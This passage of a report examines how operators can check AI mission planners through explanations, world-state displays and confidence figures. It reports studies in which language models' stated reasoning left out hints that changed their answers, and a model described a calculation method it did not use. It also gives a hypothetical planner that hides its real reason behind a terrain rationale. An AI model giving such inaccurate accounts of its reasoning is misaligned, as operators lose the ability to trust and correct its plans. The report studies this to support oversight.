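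An explanation that compares the plan with another option is often easier to understand. If the operator asks why the satellite shouldn't drift, software can simulate both choices and compare their time, fuel and coverage. This gives the operator a good basis for choosing, although it doesn't reveal what happened inside the network and is only as accurate as the simulator.

#### Reasons from a language model

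The reasons a language model gives for a plan may leave out what mattered most. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

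The reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The questions also weren't about military plans, but the same thing could easily happen in planning. For example, if the documents given to a model include an email in which the commander says he likes the northern route, the model might choose that route because of the email but justify it entirely by the terrain.

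Another Anthropic team found a similar mismatch in 2025 when it traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as the model correctly added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer's approximate size while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

Operators could test a planner's stated reason by changing the condition it cites. If the stated reason for avoiding the southern road is a damaged bridge, they can mark the bridge as repaired and run the planner again. Because a language model's answers vary, they would need to run each version several times. If the planner avoids the road equally often in both, the bridge probably wasn't decisive. It might still have been one of several reasons that were each enough to rule out the road, so operators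 would have to change the others as well.

An operator may not have time to do this during a mission, but developers could do it beforehand across hundreds of plans. They could then tell operators which kinds of explanation usually predict what the planner will do.

#### Showing the planner's picture of the world

A display could also leave out the rationale and show the facts the planner has been given, such as which bridges are open, where the enemy is and when each report arrived. The operator could then compare these with what they know, without having to judge whether an explanation is honest. In the base-defence task, the operator could see that an intelligence report was missing.

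This fits the second convoy experiment, where reasons mattered less once people could see the dangers on both routes. The list of facts should come directly from the planner's input, because a language model writing the list could leave something out or add something false. Even if the list is correct, the planner may have ignored some of the facts on it. The display would also have to pick out a few important facts, since an operator can't check hundreds.

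### Can operators use a confidence figure?

A planner can estimate its chance of success by simulating a plan many times. If 870 of 1,000 runs succeed, it can report 87%. With that many runs, luck would rarely move the figure by more than about two percentage points. But that margin doesn't cover errors in the simulator. If a spacecraft's thruster is weaker than the simulated one, the plan might succeed only 60% of the time.

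A confidence figure can also be accurate on average but wrong in the cases where it affects an operator's choice. Suppose a planner gives every plan a 90% chance of success, and 90 of 100 plans do succeed. In the 80 missions with clear weather, 98% succeed, but in the 20 with storms only 58% do. An operator whose own plans succeed 75% of the time in storms should use the planner in clear weather and plan by hand in storms. An operator who relied on the 90% figure would use the planner every time, and would have about 12 successes in the 20 stormy missions instead of 15.

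A useful confidence figure has to change with the situation. In a 2006 experiment, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this with 30 flight instructors and a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall. The other half also saw the system's continually updated confidence. Over 28 simulated approaches, the second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working.

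This is some of the most relevant evidence for confidence displays, since it involved trained pilots and a learned system. But the pilots could feel and see how the aircraft responded, while someone approving a satellite manoeuvre hours in advance cannot.

In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to an AI's accuracy on each case but didn't make the final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people may also need knowledge the AI lacks. For example, if a planner shows low confidence because of a storm, the operator still needs to know how to deal with the storm.

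A language model may give an especially poor estimate when asked how confident it is. Miao Xiong and colleagues reported in 2024 that the models they tested tended to be overconfident when stating their confidence in words or numbers. Comparing a model's past estimates with what happened, separately for each kind of mission, would be better, but there may be too few real missions to do this well.

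#### Presenting the figure

People often misread probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that an increase from 95% to 99% looks small, although the odds of success rise from 19:1 to 99:1. Failures fall from five in 100 missions to one. They still recommend presenting military outcomes as chances of success, because people tend to take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. Showing the chances of both success and failure might keep operators from overlooking a fivefold difference in failures, but it could also bring back some of the bias toward risk.

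They also recommend ranges and graphics over bare probabilities, though they accept that the evidence is mixed. In an air traffic control study they review, graphics showing uncertainty about speed and heading helped people, but adding the aircraft's projected path didn't significantly improve accuracy further.

Another study in their review colour-coded each source of information by reliability, with green for reliable, yellow for partly reliable and red for poor. When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people who had the colours than among those who did not. The colours could work better than a single score for the whole plan because they show the operator which source to check. Chen and colleagues also describe an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about trust and risk, but they warn that two nearly identical icons could mean different things.

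#### Warning that the situation has changed

A confidence figure that was accurate at launch can soon be out of date. One safeguard is a monitor like the watchdog on the 2026 satellite flight. Nicholas Conlon, Nisar Ahmed and colleagues at the University of Colorado have developed a related approach, in which a robot estimates its chance of completing a task.

In an online experiment published in 2022, people worked with a robot that had to cross a simulated grid. The robot's reports on its own ability helped people match their use of it to what it could do. The result is encouraging, but the participants weren't serving operators and the grid was far simpler than a military mission.

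A 2024 paper by the group deals with changes during a mission. The robot's software predicts the next sensor readings and compares them with the actual ones. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the software runs new simulations and updates the robot's chance of success. For instance, if the software had predicted firm ground and the wheels began to slip, it would reassess the route. The team tested the method in simulation and on a real robot, and demonstrated it with a person supervising, but didn't compare operators with and without its warnings.

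The threshold is hard to choose. If it's too low, the operator gets so many warnings that they may start to ignore them, and if it's too high, the warning may come after the last chance to change the plan. The updated figure will also be just as wrong as the old one if the new simulations still assume firm ground.
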